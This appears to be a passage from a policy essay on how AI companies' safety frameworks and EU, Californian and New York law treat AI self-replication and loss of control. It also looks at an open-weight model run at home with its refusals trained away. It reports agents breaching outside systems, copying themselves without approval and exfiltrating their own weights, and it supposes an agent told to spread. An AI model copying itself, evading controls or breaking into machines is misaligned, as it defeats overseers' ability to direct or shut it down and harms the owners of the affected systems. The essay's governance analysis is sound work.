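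The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic described these tasks as possible precursors to full autonomous replication or to automated AI research, so it tested for replication by testing for general engineering skill. Air and colleagues report that the February 2026 version of the policy removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. The thresholds in the July version concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research.

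OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into "tracked" categories, which can delay a release, and "research" categories, which the company only studies. A tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm
- tests can measure the ability
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
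- people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it

OpenAI put replication in a research category because its account of how replication would cause harm was "not yet sufficiently mature". It doesn't say which criteria were the problem. Measurement may have been one, since success rates depend heavily on the set-up. Replication also fits the fourth criterion awkwardly, because ordinary worms were spreading long before 2021.

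The definition leaves rather little to track. A model has the ability if it can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, obtain resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Hacking is a tracked category, so an agent that broke into servers to copy itself would count under hacking instead. Without hacking, the replication category mostly covers ordinary administration combined with fraud and persistence.

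Critics objected to the new policy at the time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 forum post, points out that the policy barely addressed a model stealing its own weights. The old policy had aimed for "containment", which was meant to cover both thieves getting in and the model getting out, whereas the new one covered only security. The post adds that the old policy's containment measures did not really cover both at the ASL-3 level either.

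The companies had a reasonable case for dropping the replication trigger. Every good coding model would soon meet a replication threshold, which would be a poor measure of how dangerous any of them was. Anthropic also says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections because of the risk from weapons, so a replication trigger for the same protections would now add little. OpenAI's hacking threshold has partly served the same purpose as a replication trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, which requires stronger safeguards.

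But the critics are right that neither company put anything definite in its place, since neither policy names a level of ability at which replication would matter again. Anthropic's reasoning referred to the levels of ability it had considered in 2023, and its models have since become far better at the task Palisade set. OpenAI's framework lists "convert" replication to a tracked category as a possible response but gives no criteria for doing so. A better trigger might be an agent's access instead of its skill. Any model that can deploy software and works on a network that holds its weights would then need controls on outgoing traffic, whatever its score on a replication test. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face incident, when it tightened controls on research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It also plans to revise its framework.

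### What laws and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes loss of control one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names self-replication as one possible cause. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must report serious security breaches, including a model exfiltrating its own weights, within five days.

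The reporting duty may be narrower in practice. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the Act's own duty is uncertain because it depends heavily on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. A developer could similarly decide that an agent's unauthorised copy of itself had caused no serious harm, and not report it.

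California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These include a model evading its developer's or user's control, but only if that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control within 15 days if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. An agent that copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody might not trigger either reporting requirement. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

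These requirements already influence how companies describe the risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code. Its definition of loss of control covers both evading a developer's or user's controls and autonomous conduct that would be theft, extortion or a violent crime if a person did it. The insurance company's assistant could move servers on request without meeting this definition, but an agent that stole money to rent a server would meet it. Californian officials still have to settle much of what their law means in practice. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that their choices will matter in the rest of the United States and abroad.

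In Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, asked for something much stricter. The first red line in their statement is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Taken literally, this forbids an ability, and by March 2025 Pan and colleagues had found that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could copy themselves. It would also rule out a move that the insurance company approves but the assistant carries out alone, because the red line requires human assistance as well as approval.

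The statement would work better as a rule about acts, under which no AI system may copy itself without someone's approval. Engineers could accept that rule, and an international agreement could adopt it without any country having to make its models worse at computing. Inspectors would have a harder job, because they would have to find an unapproved copy instead of testing a model for an ability before its release.

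### An open model on a private computer

Suppose someone downloads Qwen3.6-27B, trains away its refusals and runs it at home with an instruction to spread. The model fits on a powerful consumer graphics card, so no AI company or cloud provider is involved.

Most of the controls cannot be applied because the weights are already public and the person running the agent decides what it may do and spend. The developer's last chance to act was before the release. A company that promises to test a model before publishing its weights, as OpenAI's framework requires for its own models, can still hold back the next one. But Alibaba, which makes Qwen, was not on the EU's first list of companies that had signed the code of practice.

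American state law would probably not cover the model either. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number BIS used. A common estimate of training effort is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 27 billion parameters would therefore need

10²⁶ / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 600 trillion, to reach the threshold. Developers have generally reported using tens of trillions. The EU presumes that a model is among the most powerful at 10²⁵ operations, or about 60 trillion tokens for a model this size, which is at least within reach. So lawmakers who wanted to regulate the largest models have mostly left out the one that copied itself across three continents.

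This hardly matters while the agent stays on its owner's machines, because the owner can make as many copies as the hardware will hold and can unplug them all. To spread further, the agent has to get onto someone else's machine, where several controls apply again. Breaking in is a crime, and this time a person intended it. A cloud company may ask for identification, and a business with a list of its approved servers may notice one that isn't on it.

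Each of these depends on the owner of the next machine taking some care. A bank probably will, but a family with an old television box probably won't notice that the box is running part of a language model, and might not know what to do if they did.
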